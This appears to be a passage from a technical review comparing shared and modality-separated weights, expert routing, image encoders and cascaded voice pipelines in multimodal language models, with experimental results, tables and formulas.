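Han and colleagues also separated attention differently from MoT. They gave text and images separate attention matrices and stopped text and image tokens from attending to each other. MoT has separate matrices too, but every token can still attend to tokens of the other modality. The gains could have been lost because of the blocked attention, the separate matrices, or both.

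The blocked exchange may have caused the loss even though solid colours have nothing to do with the text, because tokens can affect training without carrying useful information. For example, a text token can direct some of its attention to an uninformative image token when no earlier word is relevant. An MoT model trained on the same data would show whether the blocked exchange or the separate matrices caused the loss.

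The data may also favour sharing attention matrices between modalities. Solid colours take little capacity to learn, so the matrices lose little by serving both modalities. Photographs and their captions are more demanding, so separate matrices could help more with them. Liang and colleagues trained their comparison models on realistic data and on two and a half times as many tokens.

The two studies' results on normalisation differ less than their recommendations do. Han and colleagues separated only the model's last normalisation step, while Liang and colleagues' MoT separates the normalisation steps in every block. Liang and colleagues tested this only after separating the other weights and found almost no effect, so their results also give developers little reason to separate normalisation.

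The MoT result is the more relevant evidence about attention for a developer training on ordinary images and text, because it comes from realistic data and a model in which the modalities still exchange information. Separate attention weights also take little extra storage in some models. They would raise the total in Tong and colleagues' default model from 2.3 billion to about 2.5 billion weights.

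### How much of the gain comes from extra weights

The main objection to these comparisons is that the separated model stores more weights than the shared one. Liang and colleagues write that the two designs have nearly identical parameter counts outside the embeddings, but this is true only of active parameters.

Giving each modality its own feed-forward weights makes the model larger without increasing the number of weights each token uses, and the text layers no longer have to process images. A larger shared model could also give each modality more capacity, but it would use more compute per token. A fair test of whether separation helps only by adding weights therefore compares the separated model with a shared one of the same total size.

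In the diffusion experiments, a MoT with 760 million active parameters stores about 1.5 billion in total, roughly as many as the shared model with 1.4 billion. These counts exclude the U-Net, which is the same size in every model. The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt.

| Model | Active parameters | Stored parameters | FID (lower is better) | CLIP score | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
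| Shared | 0.76 billion | 0.76 billion | 25.58 | 0.202 | 0.251 |
| Shared | 1.4 billion | 1.4 billion | 19.32 | 0.206 | 0.286 |
| MoT | 0.76 billion | about 1.5 billion | 15.75 | 0.214 | 0.320 |

MoT improves FID by 9.8 points over the shared model of the same active size and by 3.6 points over the shared model of about the same total size. A little over a third of the FID gain therefore remains when total size is matched, as do half of the gain in CIDEr and two thirds of the gain in CLIP score. MoT also used only about half as much compute as the larger shared model, so with equal compute it could have trained for nearly twice as long.

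The FID figures are less reliable than the others. Elsewhere in the paper, the same two models score 21.1 and 24.7, although MoT's lead is again about 3.5 points. A MoT with 1.4 billion active parameters scored 15.85, no better than the smaller one. The remaining third is therefore a rough estimate, but all three measures favour MoT.

On text, however, the 760-million-parameter MoT would probably perform about as well as the small shared model and worse than the large one. In the diffusion experiments, MoT's text loss only matched that of a shared model with the same active size, and larger models generally predict text better after training on the same data. The published figures for this pair cover only images and captions.

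Liang and colleagues used a mixture of experts as another check on the effect of storing more weights. It had four feed-forward layers in each block, a learned router, and the same compute per token as the other models. With text and images only, it stored considerably more weights than MoT. At 7 billion active parameters, it learned images no faster than the shared model, but its gain on text was about as large as MoT's. Extra weights alone therefore do not explain MoT's image results, though they could explain its gain on text. The router used information from later tokens, which may have inflated the mixture of experts' text scores.

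The tests with two sets of weights for three modalities are further evidence that how a model divides its weights matters, as well as how many it has. All three versions have the same total number of weights and use the same compute, but their losses depend on which two modalities share a set.

The largest comparison by Han and colleagues is only weak evidence for separate feed-forward layers, though they present it as support. Their mixture-of-experts model, trained on two trillion tokens, had a text perplexity of 11.97, compared with 12.14 for a dense model with 3.5 billion parameters. But the mixture-of-experts model stores 13.5 billion parameters, almost four times as many, and a learned router chooses 14 of the 16 experts that each token uses. Either difference could explain the lower perplexity.

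The feed-forward experiment of Tong and colleagues lacks a control, a shared model with 2.3 billion parameters. The scaling law of Khandelwal and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how that model would perform. Under this law, a shared model trained on an even mixture of text and images performs on text as if it had only 79% of its parameters, and on images as if it had only 65%. If separate feed-forward layers removed this loss completely, a shared model would need about 1.9 billion parameters to match the separated one on text and 2.3 billion to match it on images.

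By this estimate, the larger shared model would do better on text and equally well on images, but would use about 50% more training compute. Liang and colleagues found a stronger case for separation on images, where MoT stayed ahead of a shared model of about equal size despite using less compute. The scaling law comes from models with learned experts and a different way of representing images, so it may not apply closely to either study.

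## Experts assigned by modality against experts chosen by a learned router

The separate layers in the previous section use fixed routing, in which a token's modality determines which weights process it. A mixture of experts can instead use a trained router to select the weights.

When experts are assigned by modality, anyone inspecting the model knows in advance which weights text tokens never use. A learned router may assign tokens to experts differently after further training or on unfamiliar inputs.

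Most published comparisons favour learned routing, but in two of them the model with the learned router also has far more total parameters. When both designs had the same number of experts and were trained from scratch, models with fixed groups of experts for each modality learned images much faster, and text somewhat more slowly, than models with a learned router.

### One layer per modality against many experts

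Shukor and colleagues trained encoder-free models with one image layer and one text layer in each block, and compared them with models that had eight experts per block and a learned router that picked one for each token. The models with the learned router did clearly better on captions and web documents with images, across a range of model sizes and training lengths.

As described, the learned design has eight feed-forward layers, four times as many as the fixed design. The fixed rule sends every text token to the same layer, while the router can send it to any of the eight. The better results could therefore come from the extra weights, from the freedom to mix modalities, or from both.

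Tong and colleagues compared three designs using the same data, number of tokens and FLOPs. Their model with one feed-forward layer per modality reached a text perplexity of 15.06 and a DPG-Bench image score of 0.57. With experts chosen by a learned router, perplexity fell to 12.49 and the image score rose to 0.63. A Mixture-of-Transformers (MoT) did worse than the learned-router model on both measures. The learned-router model also did best at generating images from prompts that require factual knowledge.

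These models differ even more in size, and matching their FLOPs does not correct for this difference. The mixture of experts in most of Tong and colleagues' experiments has 256 experts per block and stores 13.6 billion parameters. The model with modality-specific layers stores 2.3 billion, and an MoT of this shape would store about 2.5 billion.

A rough calculation suggests that size alone could explain the learned router's gain. Replacing a shared layer with modality-specific ones multiplied the stored weights by 1.5 and lowered text loss by 0.05. Replacing the modality-specific layers with experts chosen by a learned router multiplied the weights by 5.9 and lowered the loss by 0.19. For each doubling of stored weights, the loss fell by about 0.08 with the fixed rule and 0.07 with the router. The benefit of extra experts may not scale this simply, but these figures provide no evidence that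 the added weights were more effective with the router than with the fixed rule.

The researchers had a model that would have allowed a fairer comparison. In another experiment, they varied the number of experts from 32 to 1,008 while each token always used 16. The 32-expert model stores 2.3 billion parameters, the same as the model with modality-specific layers, and uses the same compute per token. They compared it with larger mixtures and a fully shared model, but not with the modality-specific design. Performance on both text and images improved steadily as they added experts, which confirms that the number of stored weights matters.

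The size of each expert also matters. Tong and colleagues kept total parameters and compute per token fixed while dividing the feed-forward weights into smaller experts, going from 16 experts with one used per token to 256 experts with 16 used per token. Both modalities improved substantially, but images stopped benefiting at about 64 experts, while text kept improving up to 256. A design with one large layer per modality misses this benefit. A developer can keep the modalities separate and still use smaller experts by giving each modality its own group and letting a router choose within it.

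### Equal numbers of experts

Lin, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *MoMa*, tested such a mixed design. Each block has four text experts and four image experts. A rule first sends a token to the group for its modality, and learned routing then selects experts within that group. For a token x of modality m, the output is

y = Σⱼ gⱼᵐ(x) Eⱼᵐ(x)

where the sum covers only the experts of that modality, and g is zero for any expert that does not process the token. Each expert takes the tokens with the highest scores until it has processed a quarter of the batch's tokens in its modality. On average, a token therefore passes through one expert, as it would pass through one ordinary feed-forward layer.

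The comparison model also had eight experts, all open to both modalities. Both models had 1.4 billion active parameters and a training budget of one trillion tokens, and both converted images to discrete tokens, as Chameleon does. The table shows how many times less compute each design needed than a dense model to reach the same training loss. The last column gives the capability tax of the fixed boundary, calculated from these savings.

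| Loss compared | Four text and four image experts | Eight mixed experts | Tax of the fixed boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and images | 3.7 | 3.0 | −19% |
| Text | 2.6 | 3.0 | 15% |
| Images | 5.2 | 2.8 | −46% |

Fixed groups also slowed training more. Throughput was 17% below the dense model's with fixed groups and 9% below with mixed experts, so each step took about 10% longer with fixed groups than with mixed experts. Measured in training time, the overall saving from fixed groups shrinks from 19% to about 11%, and the extra training needed for text grows from 15% to just over 25%.

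Learning on text was slower because text tokens could choose among only four experts. The faster learning on images is more surprising, because image tokens lost the same amount of choice, and the mixed model's router could have learned to reserve four experts for each modality. Lin and colleagues suggest that a router might miss a good arrangement because it starts dividing token vectors among experts early in training, when those vectors are still poor. They therefore briefly trained a model with one expert per modality, then copied each expert several times and continued training with learned routing inside each group. A fixed boundary between modalities may similarly help images by giving them their own weights from the first step.

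Learned routing also failed to speed up image learning in Liang and colleagues' mixture of experts with 7 billion active parameters. That study and MoMa both come from Meta and use a few large experts and discrete image tokens. Tong and colleagues got better images with many small experts, so the MoMa comparison may understate what a learned router can achieve.

The measured savings also do not account for a problem that arises during text generation. In training, each expert picks its tokens by comparing scores across the whole batch, including tokens that come later in a document. Those later tokens do not exist yet during generation, so Lin and colleagues trained small additional routers to predict which experts would have picked a token. Any mistakes these routers make would reduce the savings of both designs in practice.

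Fixed groups also constrain the mix of training data. If one GPU receives far more text than images, its text experts take longer and other GPUs have to wait. Lin and colleagues avoided this by giving each GPU text and image data in the same ratio as the text and image experts.

### Choosing where to put the boundary

An even split between text and image experts is only a guess at what each modality needs, which Tong and colleagues argue is hard to determine in advance. In their model with a learned router, many more experts handled mainly text than mainly images, even though an extra loss term encouraged the router to use all experts evenly. If text benefits from more experts, MoMa's split of four text experts and four image experts may have given text too few. A split that favoured text might have removed MoMa's disadvantage on text but reduced its gain on images.

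A developer can also set only a small part of the routing by rule. In one version of the Tong model, a rule chooses one of each token's 16 experts by modality, and the router chooses the other 15. After 57 billion training tokens, this version had a text perplexity of 14.785, compared with 14.794 for a version with one expert shared by all tokens and 14.802 for a version with fully learned routing.

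The difference between 14.785 and 14.802 corresponds to 0.04% of the loss, far less than the variation of up to 0.3% that Khandelwal and colleagues saw between repeated runs. Perplexity on in-house notes improved from 27.39 to 27.16, also within that range. These results are therefore no real evidence that reserving an expert for each modality improves the model, but they suggest that it does no measurable harm. Someone inspecting the model would have a set of weights with a known modality in every block, though the router would still choose most of the experts.

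Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 (2025) used a stricter boundary, modality-isolated routing, which gives text and image tokens separate experts. According to Zheng and colleagues, its successor, ERNIE 5.0, instead uses modality-agnostic routing and trains text, images, video and audio under one objective. The change is consistent with the results of Tong and colleagues, but it does not show which kind of routing works better, because a new generation of a commercial model usually changes much else too.

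### Measuring how far experts specialise

Learned routing would give inspectors much of what they want if the router separated the modalities without a rule. Shukor and colleagues measure this separation with a score based on entropy. For an expert that receives a share p of text tokens and 1 − p of image tokens, the score is 1 − H(p), where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If 90% of an expert's tokens are text, H is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 ≈ 0.47, and the score is 0.53. Scores range from 0 for an expert with an even mix to 1 for an expert that processes only one modality. A layer's score is the average of its experts' scores.

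If text and images supply equal numbers of tokens and every expert processes the same number, the average score is the mutual information between expert and modality. This measures how much knowing which expert processed a token helps in guessing the token's modality. It ranges from 0, when knowing the expert doesn't help, to 1 bit, when it is enough to identify the modality with certainty.

Tong and colleagues use a different formula:

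S = (r_text − r_image) / (r_text + r_image)

Here r is the rate at which tokens of a modality use the expert. They call an expert a text expert if S is above 0.5, which means that text tokens use it more than three times as often as image tokens do. An expert with S below −0.5 is an image expert, and one in between is multimodal. Using rates corrects for unequal amounts of data. Without this correction, an unspecialised expert that received a random sample from a batch with 90% text would score 0.53 on the entropy measure.

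The two scales differ considerably for partly specialised experts:

| Text share, corrected for amounts of data | 1 − H(p) | S |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

Both groups found that experts specialised in models trained from random weights. Shukor and colleagues examined a model with 1 billion active parameters after training on 300 billion tokens. Its specialisation score was high in the early layers, lower in the middle and higher again in the last layers, both on captions and on web documents with images.

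Tong and colleagues examined a model with 1.5 billion active parameters after training on a trillion tokens. Text experts dominated its early layers, while image experts and multimodal experts became more common in later ones. The designers had set a small part of this division in advance by fixing one expert per modality in each block, but the router was free to assign the other 254 experts.

In all the studies, the modalities use more separate experts in early layers and share more of them in later layers. Only Shukor and colleagues report that separation rises again at the end of the network. This rise may matter little in practice in the last block. Their training loss covers only text, and no later attention step can use what the last feed-forward layer does to an image token. The loss therefore provides almost no training signal for choosing between experts for image tokens there. This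 does not explain any rise in the blocks before the last one.

If learned routers already separate the modalities in the early layers, fixing that separation there should hurt performance less than fixing it in every layer. A model with experts assigned by modality in the early layers and learned routing in the later ones would test this. It would also give image and text tokens separate feed-forward weights in the layers where an encoder-free model begins to process an image.

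### Models whose experts stay mixed

In *Soft Modality-Guided Expert Specialization in MoE-VLMs*, Bo, Li and colleagues (2026) found much weaker specialisation in models that began training on images late. They added a pretrained image encoder to each of four pretrained language models with learned experts. They first trained only the connection between the encoder and the language model, on 558,000 captioned images, and then everything except the encoder, on 665,000 instruction examples.

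Their specialisation index averages the absolute value of S over all experts and layers. With ordinary learned routing, it was 0.177 for the model based on DeepSeekMoE, 0.205 for OLMoE, 0.284 for Qwen3 and 0.380 for Moonlight. An index of 0.177 corresponds to a typical split of about 59% to 41%, so most experts in that model processed a mixture of modalities.

The difference in training probably explains why these experts specialised less. Every expert had already learned to process text, and the router had only a short time to rearrange them for images. In the models of Shukor and Tong, the experts and routers learned from both modalities from the start. Other factors also matter, because the four language models varied widely after the same fine-tuning. Bo and colleagues suggest that Moonlight's architecture and pretraining encourage separation, which fits its different method of scoring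 experts. The studies also report specialisation in different ways, so their models may differ less than the descriptions suggest.

Bo and colleagues then set fixed limits on which experts each modality could use in the pretrained models. Compared with ordinary learned routing, assigning each expert to a single modality lowered scores by an average of 4.4% on image tasks and 22.2% on language tasks. A hybrid design, in which both modalities could also use some shared experts, lowered them by 3.1% and 17.4%.

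The language scores depend closely on how many of the original experts text tokens could still use, so these losses are weaker evidence against fixed boundaries than they may appear. The two models below have 64 routed experts per layer. For each number of experts available to text, the table gives the average relative change in language scores, or the range if the researchers tested several arrangements.

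| Experts open to text | DeepSeekMoE | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0% | 0% |
| 48 | −9.6% to −14.5% | −14.7% to −18.7% |
| 40 | −20.7% | −23.4% |
| 32 | −26.2% | −34.1% |

Most of the damage to language therefore seems to come from cutting text tokens off from experts that had learned to process them. A developer could avoid this by keeping all the existing experts for text and adding new ones for images, much as LMFusion added image weights to Llama-3. The Bo experiments show that dividing a finished model's experts between modalities is a bad idea, but not how much a boundary harms performance in a model that has one from the start.

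They also proposed a way to encourage specialisation without a strict rule. Their method, SMoES, gives each token a modality score that can change from layer to layer. In one version, a text token starts at 1 and an image token at 0. When an image token attends to text, its score moves towards 1 in proportion to the attention. The method also sorts the experts of each layer into eight groups, called bins, according to how much text they process. An extra training objective then increases the mutual information between a token's modality M and the bin B that processes it:

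I(M; B) = Σ P(m, b) log [P(m, b) / (P(m) P(b))]

If text and image tokens use every bin at the same rates, the fraction inside the logarithm is 1 and the sum is 0. The sum grows as text tokens concentrate in some bins and image tokens in others. Because token scores can take values between 0 and 1, the objective pushes tokens with mixed information less strongly towards one side.

Averaged over the four models, this version improved image tasks by 1.0% and language tasks by 4.4% relative to ordinary learned routing. The gains did not simply increase with specialisation, as these results for the DeepSeekMoE model show:

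| Routing | Specialisation index | Image tasks | Language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learned routing | 0.177 | 0% | 0% |
| Bins without the extra objective | 0.415 | +0.9% | +3.0% |
| Extra objective with changing scores | 0.487 | +1.8% | +6.2% |
| Extra objective with fixed text and image labels | 0.904 | −0.8% | +0.5% |

About half of the improvement came from the bins alone. One likely reason is that the method balances the workload only within each bin, so the router no longer has to spread tokens evenly over all the experts. With fixed labels, the experts became almost completely specialised, but the gain disappeared on image tasks and nearly disappeared on language.

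The language averages are sensitive to small changes on difficult tests. Each is the mean of the relative changes on six benchmarks. On one of these, GSM8K, the DeepSeekMoE model solved only 10.5% of the mathematics problems, so a change of one percentage point there moves the language average by about 1.6 percentage points. The 6.2% improvement may therefore reflect fairly small changes in ability. The largest losses from fixed boundaries are harder to attribute to noise.

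The best version for this model also separates the modalities much less than a fixed rule would guarantee. Its index of 0.487 corresponds to a typical split of about 74% to 26%, so switching off the experts that mainly process images would still disrupt text processing.

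## Separate paths for understanding images and generating them

The routing rules in the last two sections treat all image tokens alike. When a model both reads and generates images, developers can also separate these two functions. They can use one encoder for images the model reads and another for images it generates, process the two kinds of image token with different transformer weights, or do both.

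Experiments in 2024 and 2025 favoured separating both the encoders and the weights. The case for two encoders has since become much weaker, because researchers found a way to generate images from the same vectors that work well for understanding them. Separate weights still helped in a controlled comparison from September 2026.

### Why the two tasks seemed to need different encoders

Answering a question about a photograph mainly requires identifying what the photograph shows. SigLIP and similar encoders learn to do this by matching images with captions, and that training doesn't directly reward keeping the exact colour of every pixel. Generating an image also requires getting textures and edges right.

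Many image generators therefore use a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks that learn to compress an image and reconstruct it. The VAE of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, turns the 196,608 colour values of a 256-by-256-pixel image into 4,096 numbers. A diffusion model generates such numbers, and the VAE's second network converts them into pixels.

The compressed numbers work poorly for recognising what an image shows. In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a linear classifier to name the main object in a picture. It was right about 8% of the time with vectors from Stable Diffusion's VAE and 79% with vectors from a small version of SigLIP 2.

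### The Janus experiments

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested in *Janus* whether a model does better with separate encoders for understanding and generating images. Their DeepSeek model sends every token through one transformer with 1.3 billion parameters. It uses SigLIP to process the images it reads and a separate tokenizer to represent the images it generates as discrete codes from a list of 16,384.

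The researchers compared this design with models that used one tokenizer for both tasks, either the ordinary image tokenizer or a "semantic" one they had trained to reproduce SigLIP's vectors as well as the pixels. MMBench and SEED-Bench are sets of questions about images.

| Encoder | Training tasks | MMBench | SEED-Bench | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tokenizer | Both | 35.0 | 34.9 | 8.72 |
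| Semantic tokenizer | Both | 52.7 | 54.9 | 7.11 |
| Semantic tokenizer | Reading only | 62.1 | 60.8 | – |
| SigLIP and ordinary tokenizer | Both | 69.4 | 63.7 | 8.53 |
| SigLIP | Reading only | 70.6 | 64.8 | – |

On MMBench, the model with two encoders scored 16.7 points higher than the better single-encoder model, which used a semantic tokenizer. About half of this lead came from SigLIP being the better encoder, since it beat the semantic tokenizer by 8.5 points even when the models were trained only to understand images. The other half suggests a conflict between understanding and generating images, because learning to generate them lowered the score of the model with the semantic tokenizer by 9.4 points and that of the model with two encoders by only 1.2.

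Using two encoders improved image understanding in this experiment, but not generation. The shared semantic tokenizer produced better images, with an FID of 7.11 against 8.53 for the two-encoder setup. The researchers suggest that the shared tokenizer's codes may be easier for a language model to predict because they reflect meaning, or that its larger encoder may have helped.

In *Janus-Pro*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) kept the Janus architecture and scaled it up to 7 billion parameters. They credit the separate encoders for the model's good results but did not test a version without them. They also changed the training schedule and added about 90 million samples for image understanding and 72 million synthetic images for generation. The MMBench score rose from 69.4 to 79.2. A version about as large as the original Janus scored 75.5, so the new data and training probably account for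 about 6 of the 10 points.

### Separate weights in BAGEL

Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining*, separated the transformer's weights as well as the encoders. Their model, BAGEL, reads images through SigLIP 2 and generates them with the VAE from the FLUX image generator. It is a Mixture-of-Transformers (MoT) with two sets of weights. The "understanding expert" processes both text tokens and SigLIP 2 tokens, and the "generation expert" processes VAE tokens.

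BAGEL assigns image tokens to experts according to which encoder produced them, so the same image can pass through both experts. If a user uploads a photograph and asks BAGEL to add a hat, the model encodes the photograph twice, once with SigLIP 2 and once with a VAE. The understanding expert processes the SigLIP 2 tokens, while the generation expert processes the VAE tokens and the noisy tokens that will become the new image. The noisy tokens can attend to the text and to both versions of the photograph.

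To choose this design, Deng and colleagues trained three versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on the same data and with the same number of FLOPs. One was dense, one had an extra set of feed-forward layers for VAE tokens, and one had a full extra set of weights. The version with the full extra set had the lowest loss. Its advantage was clear on generation but smaller and noisier on understanding.

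The researchers published only loss curves for this comparison, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge. The separated versions also store about twice as many weights as the dense one, and the comparison had no larger dense model as a control. Generation data outnumbered understanding data four to one, and a different mix might change the gap. The encoders stayed the same throughout, so the experiment supports separate weights but doesn't test separate encoders.

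### Representation autoencoders

Zheng, Ma and colleagues questioned whether image generation needs a VAE. They froze a pretrained encoder such as SigLIP 2 and trained a decoder to turn its vectors back into pixels, a combination they call a representation autoencoder (RAE). The encoder remains as good at understanding images as before because its weights do not change.

The decoder recovered more detail than many researchers had expected. The RAE with SigLIP 2 had an FID of 0.53 between original and reconstructed images, compared with 0.62 for Stable Diffusion's VAE (lower is better). One likely reason is that the encoder hardly compresses the image. The small version of SigLIP 2 represents a 256-by-256-pixel image as 256 tokens of 768 numbers each, or 196,608 numbers, which is as many as the image has colour values.

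Generating these vectors was harder. With a standard diffusion transformer, a large model had an FID of 23.1 on RAE vectors and 7.1 on VAE vectors. On their own, these results would have suggested that generation needed its own representation.

Part of the problem was the transformer's width, the number of values it uses to represent each token. Diffusion training adds noise to all 768 numbers in a token, and the model has to predict this noise along with the image. A transformer with a width of 384 cannot express the full prediction. For a model trained on a single image, Zheng, Ma and colleagues derived a lower limit on the loss:

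loss ≥ (n − d) / n

Here n is the number of values in an image token and d is the transformer's width. The limit is (768 − 384) / 768 = 0.5, and the narrow model's measured loss was 0.52. Doubling the number of layers did not solve this, but a wide enough transformer reached a loss of 0.024.

The amount of noise also needed to change. Noise averages out over a larger set of numbers, so the same proportion hides less of the image. Tong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, used an adjustment that depends on the number of values m in the image representation:

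t′ = αt / (1 + (α − 1)t), with α = √(m / 4096)

In this formula, t is the original share of noise and t′ the adjusted one. The larger SigLIP 2 encoder produces 256 × 1,152 = 294,912 values, so α is about 8.5, and a training example that would have been 50% noise becomes 89% noise. The adjustment raised the score on GenEval, which tests whether images match their prompts, from 23.6 to 49.6.

After solving these problems, the researchers compared an RAE with the newer FLUX VAE. The VAE system still used SigLIP 2 to read images, so it had two encoders, as BAGEL does. With a 1.5-billion-parameter language model and a 2.4-billion-parameter diffusion transformer, the RAE system's shared encoder made training 4.0 times faster as measured by GenEval and 4.6 times faster as measured by DPG-Bench. It also did better at every other size of diffusion transformer they tried, from 0.5 to 9.8 billion parameters.

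The FLUX VAE still reconstructs images more accurately, especially images that contain text:

| Reconstruction FID (lower is better) | ImageNet photographs | Images of text |
|---|---|---|
| VAE from SDXL, a later Stable Diffusion model | 0.930 | 2.057 |
| RAE with SigLIP 2 | 0.435 | 1.621 |
| VAE from FLUX | 0.288 | 0.638 |

RAEs therefore remove only part of the original reason for separate encoders. Some of the remaining gap comes from the decoder's training data. Adding images of text to that data lowered the RAE's score on such images from 2.406 to 1.621.

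### One encoder against two

Tong and colleagues made a similar comparison with their jointly pretrained model. A version that used SigLIP 2 to read images and Stable Diffusion's VAE to generate them had a higher text perplexity and a lower DPG-Bench score than one that used SigLIP 2 for both. On WISE, which tests whether a model can use factual knowledge to generate images, models that generated from SigLIP 2 vectors scored three to four times as high as those that used VAEs, including the version with two encoders.

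The shared encoder explains much of the contrast with Janus. In the Janus experiment, both tasks had to use a tokenizer that imitated SigLIP but was worse at image understanding. An RAE lets both tasks use the real encoder, so sharing no longer requires weaker image understanding. Improving the shared component can remove a measured benefit of separation, so the Janus result doesn't show that sharing will always hurt performance.

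The newer evidence has limits too. The two RAE studies and the experiments by Tong and colleagues share several authors, so they are not fully independent. GenEval, DPG-Bench and WISE mostly test whether an image shows the right content, which may favour vectors that represent meaning, and they would reveal little about blurred small print. The published comparison between one encoder and two also omits scores on questions about images, although both versions use SigLIP 2 to understand images.

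Tong and colleagues also measured how often the router in their mixture-of-experts model chose each expert when the model described images and when it generated them. The correlation between the two sets of frequencies was at least 0.90 in every layer. It would have been low or negative if the router had used some image experts for understanding and others for generation, as BAGEL does under a fixed rule.

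The two tasks could use the experts differently and still show a high correlation. Both rarely use experts that mainly process text, so including those experts in the calculation raises the correlation. Suppose image tokens use 100 of 256 experts, at rates that vary by about 20% around their average. Even if the two tasks had unrelated preferences among those 100 experts, the correlation across all 256 would be about 0.94. The model also had only one encoder, and a router might separate the tasks more if their image tokens came from different encoders.

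### Whether separate weights still help

A model can use the same encoder for understanding and generating images but separate weights after it. Tong, Zheng and colleagues found that training on generation did not make their model worse at understanding images, but a separate diffusion transformer generated the images.

Wu, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models*, tested separate weights without a pretrained encoder or VAE. Their models read and produce pixels directly, and all start from a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. In the first design, every token uses the language model's weights. In the second, all image tokens have their own branch, which starts from random weights. In the third, only the images the model generates have their own branch, while text and the images it reads use the language model's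 weights. This third design is similar to BAGEL's division.

"Text and charts" and "spatial tasks" in the table are average scores on image questions. GenEval2 is a newer test of whether generated images match their prompts, and HPSv3 estimates how much people would like the images.

| Separate weights for | Training tasks | Text and charts | Spatial tasks | GenEval2 | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
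| Nothing | One per model | 72.0 | 60.7 | 51.2 | 7.05 |
| Nothing | Both | 72.1 | 61.8 | 51.0 | 5.92 |
| All images | One per model | 66.8 | 59.5 | 57.6 | 7.72 |
| All images | Both | 62.1 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 7.97 |
| Generated images | Both | 72.1 | 62.4 | 64.0 | 7.90 |

In the fully shared model, learning both tasks slightly improved image understanding but reduced the estimated appeal of the generated images. In the model with separate weights for all images, learning both tasks improved generation but harmed understanding. Using separate weights only for generated images gave good results on both tasks, so performance depends on which images get separate weights as much as on whether any do.

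Some of the differences may have other causes. The model with separate weights for all images learned to read them with a branch that started from random values, and it might have done better starting from a copy of the language model's weights, as in LMFusion. The function-based design also used 20% of its training data for reconstructing partly hidden images, a task the other designs did not train on. Both separated designs store more weights than the shared one. The researchers did not test a mixture of experts with learned routing.

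Comparisons of finished systems also suggest that sharing weights can harm image understanding. *UniG2U-Bench* (2026) reports that unified models score lower on most understanding tasks than the image-understanding models they were built from, and attributes the decline to shared weights. But the unified models also had different further training, so this evidence is weaker than a controlled experiment.

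### What models of 2026 have done

Developers are still trying different designs. *Twins* (2026) and *UniSpace* (2026) use one continuous representation for understanding and generating images, while *Unified Multimodal Autoregressive Modeling with Shared Context-Visual Tokenizer is Key to Unification* (2026) uses one set of discrete codes for both. *UniDDT* (2026) shares the image representation but keeps a separate diffusion component.

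*Representation Forcing for Bottleneck-Free Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) removes the VAE in another way. The model first predicts vectors that describe the image's content, then uses them as a guide to generate pixels in the same transformer. It matched the best unified models with VAEs on image generation, and generally did better on understanding than a version of itself with a VAE.

*Steering Visual Generation in Unified Multimodal Models with Understanding Supervision* (2026) and *What Generation Knows* (2026) both report that current models increasingly use separate representations. SenseNova-U1, a model from April 2026 that An and colleagues list as an MoT, has 18 billion parameters, of which 8 billion are active.

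The choice also affects what a model can do with its own images. *Twins* points out that BAGEL generates only VAE vectors, so it must re-encode a finished image before reading it fully. With an RAE, the language model can read the generated vectors directly. Tong, Zheng and colleagues used this to let the model judge several candidate images before converting any of them into pixels.

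## Pipelines whose parts exchange only text

Text-only pipelines, the most separated design, are common in voice assistants, where engineers usually call them cascades. A speech recogniser transcribes the user's words, a language model generates a reply, and a synthesiser turns the reply into speech. Pipelines for images start with a captioner instead.

When only the words of a spoken question matter, passing on a transcript lowers accuracy by about two points, a smaller drop than many speech models show when they process the audio directly. Pipelines have a clearer disadvantage when the answer depends on tone of voice or on a visual detail that the caption leaves out.

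### How OpenAI replaced its voice pipeline

Before GPT-4o, ChatGPT's Voice Mode was a pipeline of three models. According to OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), the pipeline's average response time was 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. GPT-4 received only the transcript, so it had no direct access to tone, background noise or the presence of several speakers. The pipeline also could not laugh, sing or express emotion.

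OpenAI trained GPT-4o on text, images and audio together, and one network processes all inputs and outputs. GPT-4o responded to speech in 320 milliseconds on average, about 17 times as fast as the GPT-4 pipeline. Removing the text stages explains only part of this improvement, because GPT-4o was also a faster language model than its predecessor. If the two earlier versions of Voice Mode used the same recogniser and synthesiser, the 2.6-second difference between them came from the language model alone.

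OpenAI has since split some of the work between models again. In *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, Uberti and Malkani (2026) describe GPT-Live, whose voice model can process incoming speech while it talks. For harder questions, GPT-Live calls a second model, such as GPT-5.5, which runs in the background. Uberti and Malkani do not specify whether the two models exchange only text.

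### Questions that depend only on the words

Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, defines what a transcript loses for a given task as

ΔI = I(A; Y) − I(T; Y)

where A is the audio, T the transcript, Y the correct answer and I the mutual information. The recogniser computes T from A, so the transcript cannot contain more information about the answer than the recording does. An ideal model would therefore do at least as well with the audio. Real models often do worse because they fail to use what the audio contains.

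In *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs*, Cuervo, Seto and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of loss on written and spoken versions of six benchmarks. The language model Qwen2.5-7B averaged about 81.6% on the written questions. When Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, transcribed the spoken versions for it, the average fell by 2.2 points to 79.4%.

The researchers also built a speech model, SALAD-7B, from the same language model. An audio encoder and a small adapter pass vectors to the language model, so it is an encoder-based model rather than a fully shared one. It scored 75.4% on the spoken questions but 82.2% on the written ones, so it had not forgotten how to answer them. Its predictions changed when the same question arrived as speech. Cuervo and colleagues call this misalignment and measure it as

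M = Σ D_KL(P(next token | text) ‖ P(next token | speech))

D_KL is zero when the two predictions are identical and grows as they diverge. In smaller training runs, misalignment alone explained about 75% of the variation in speech performance.

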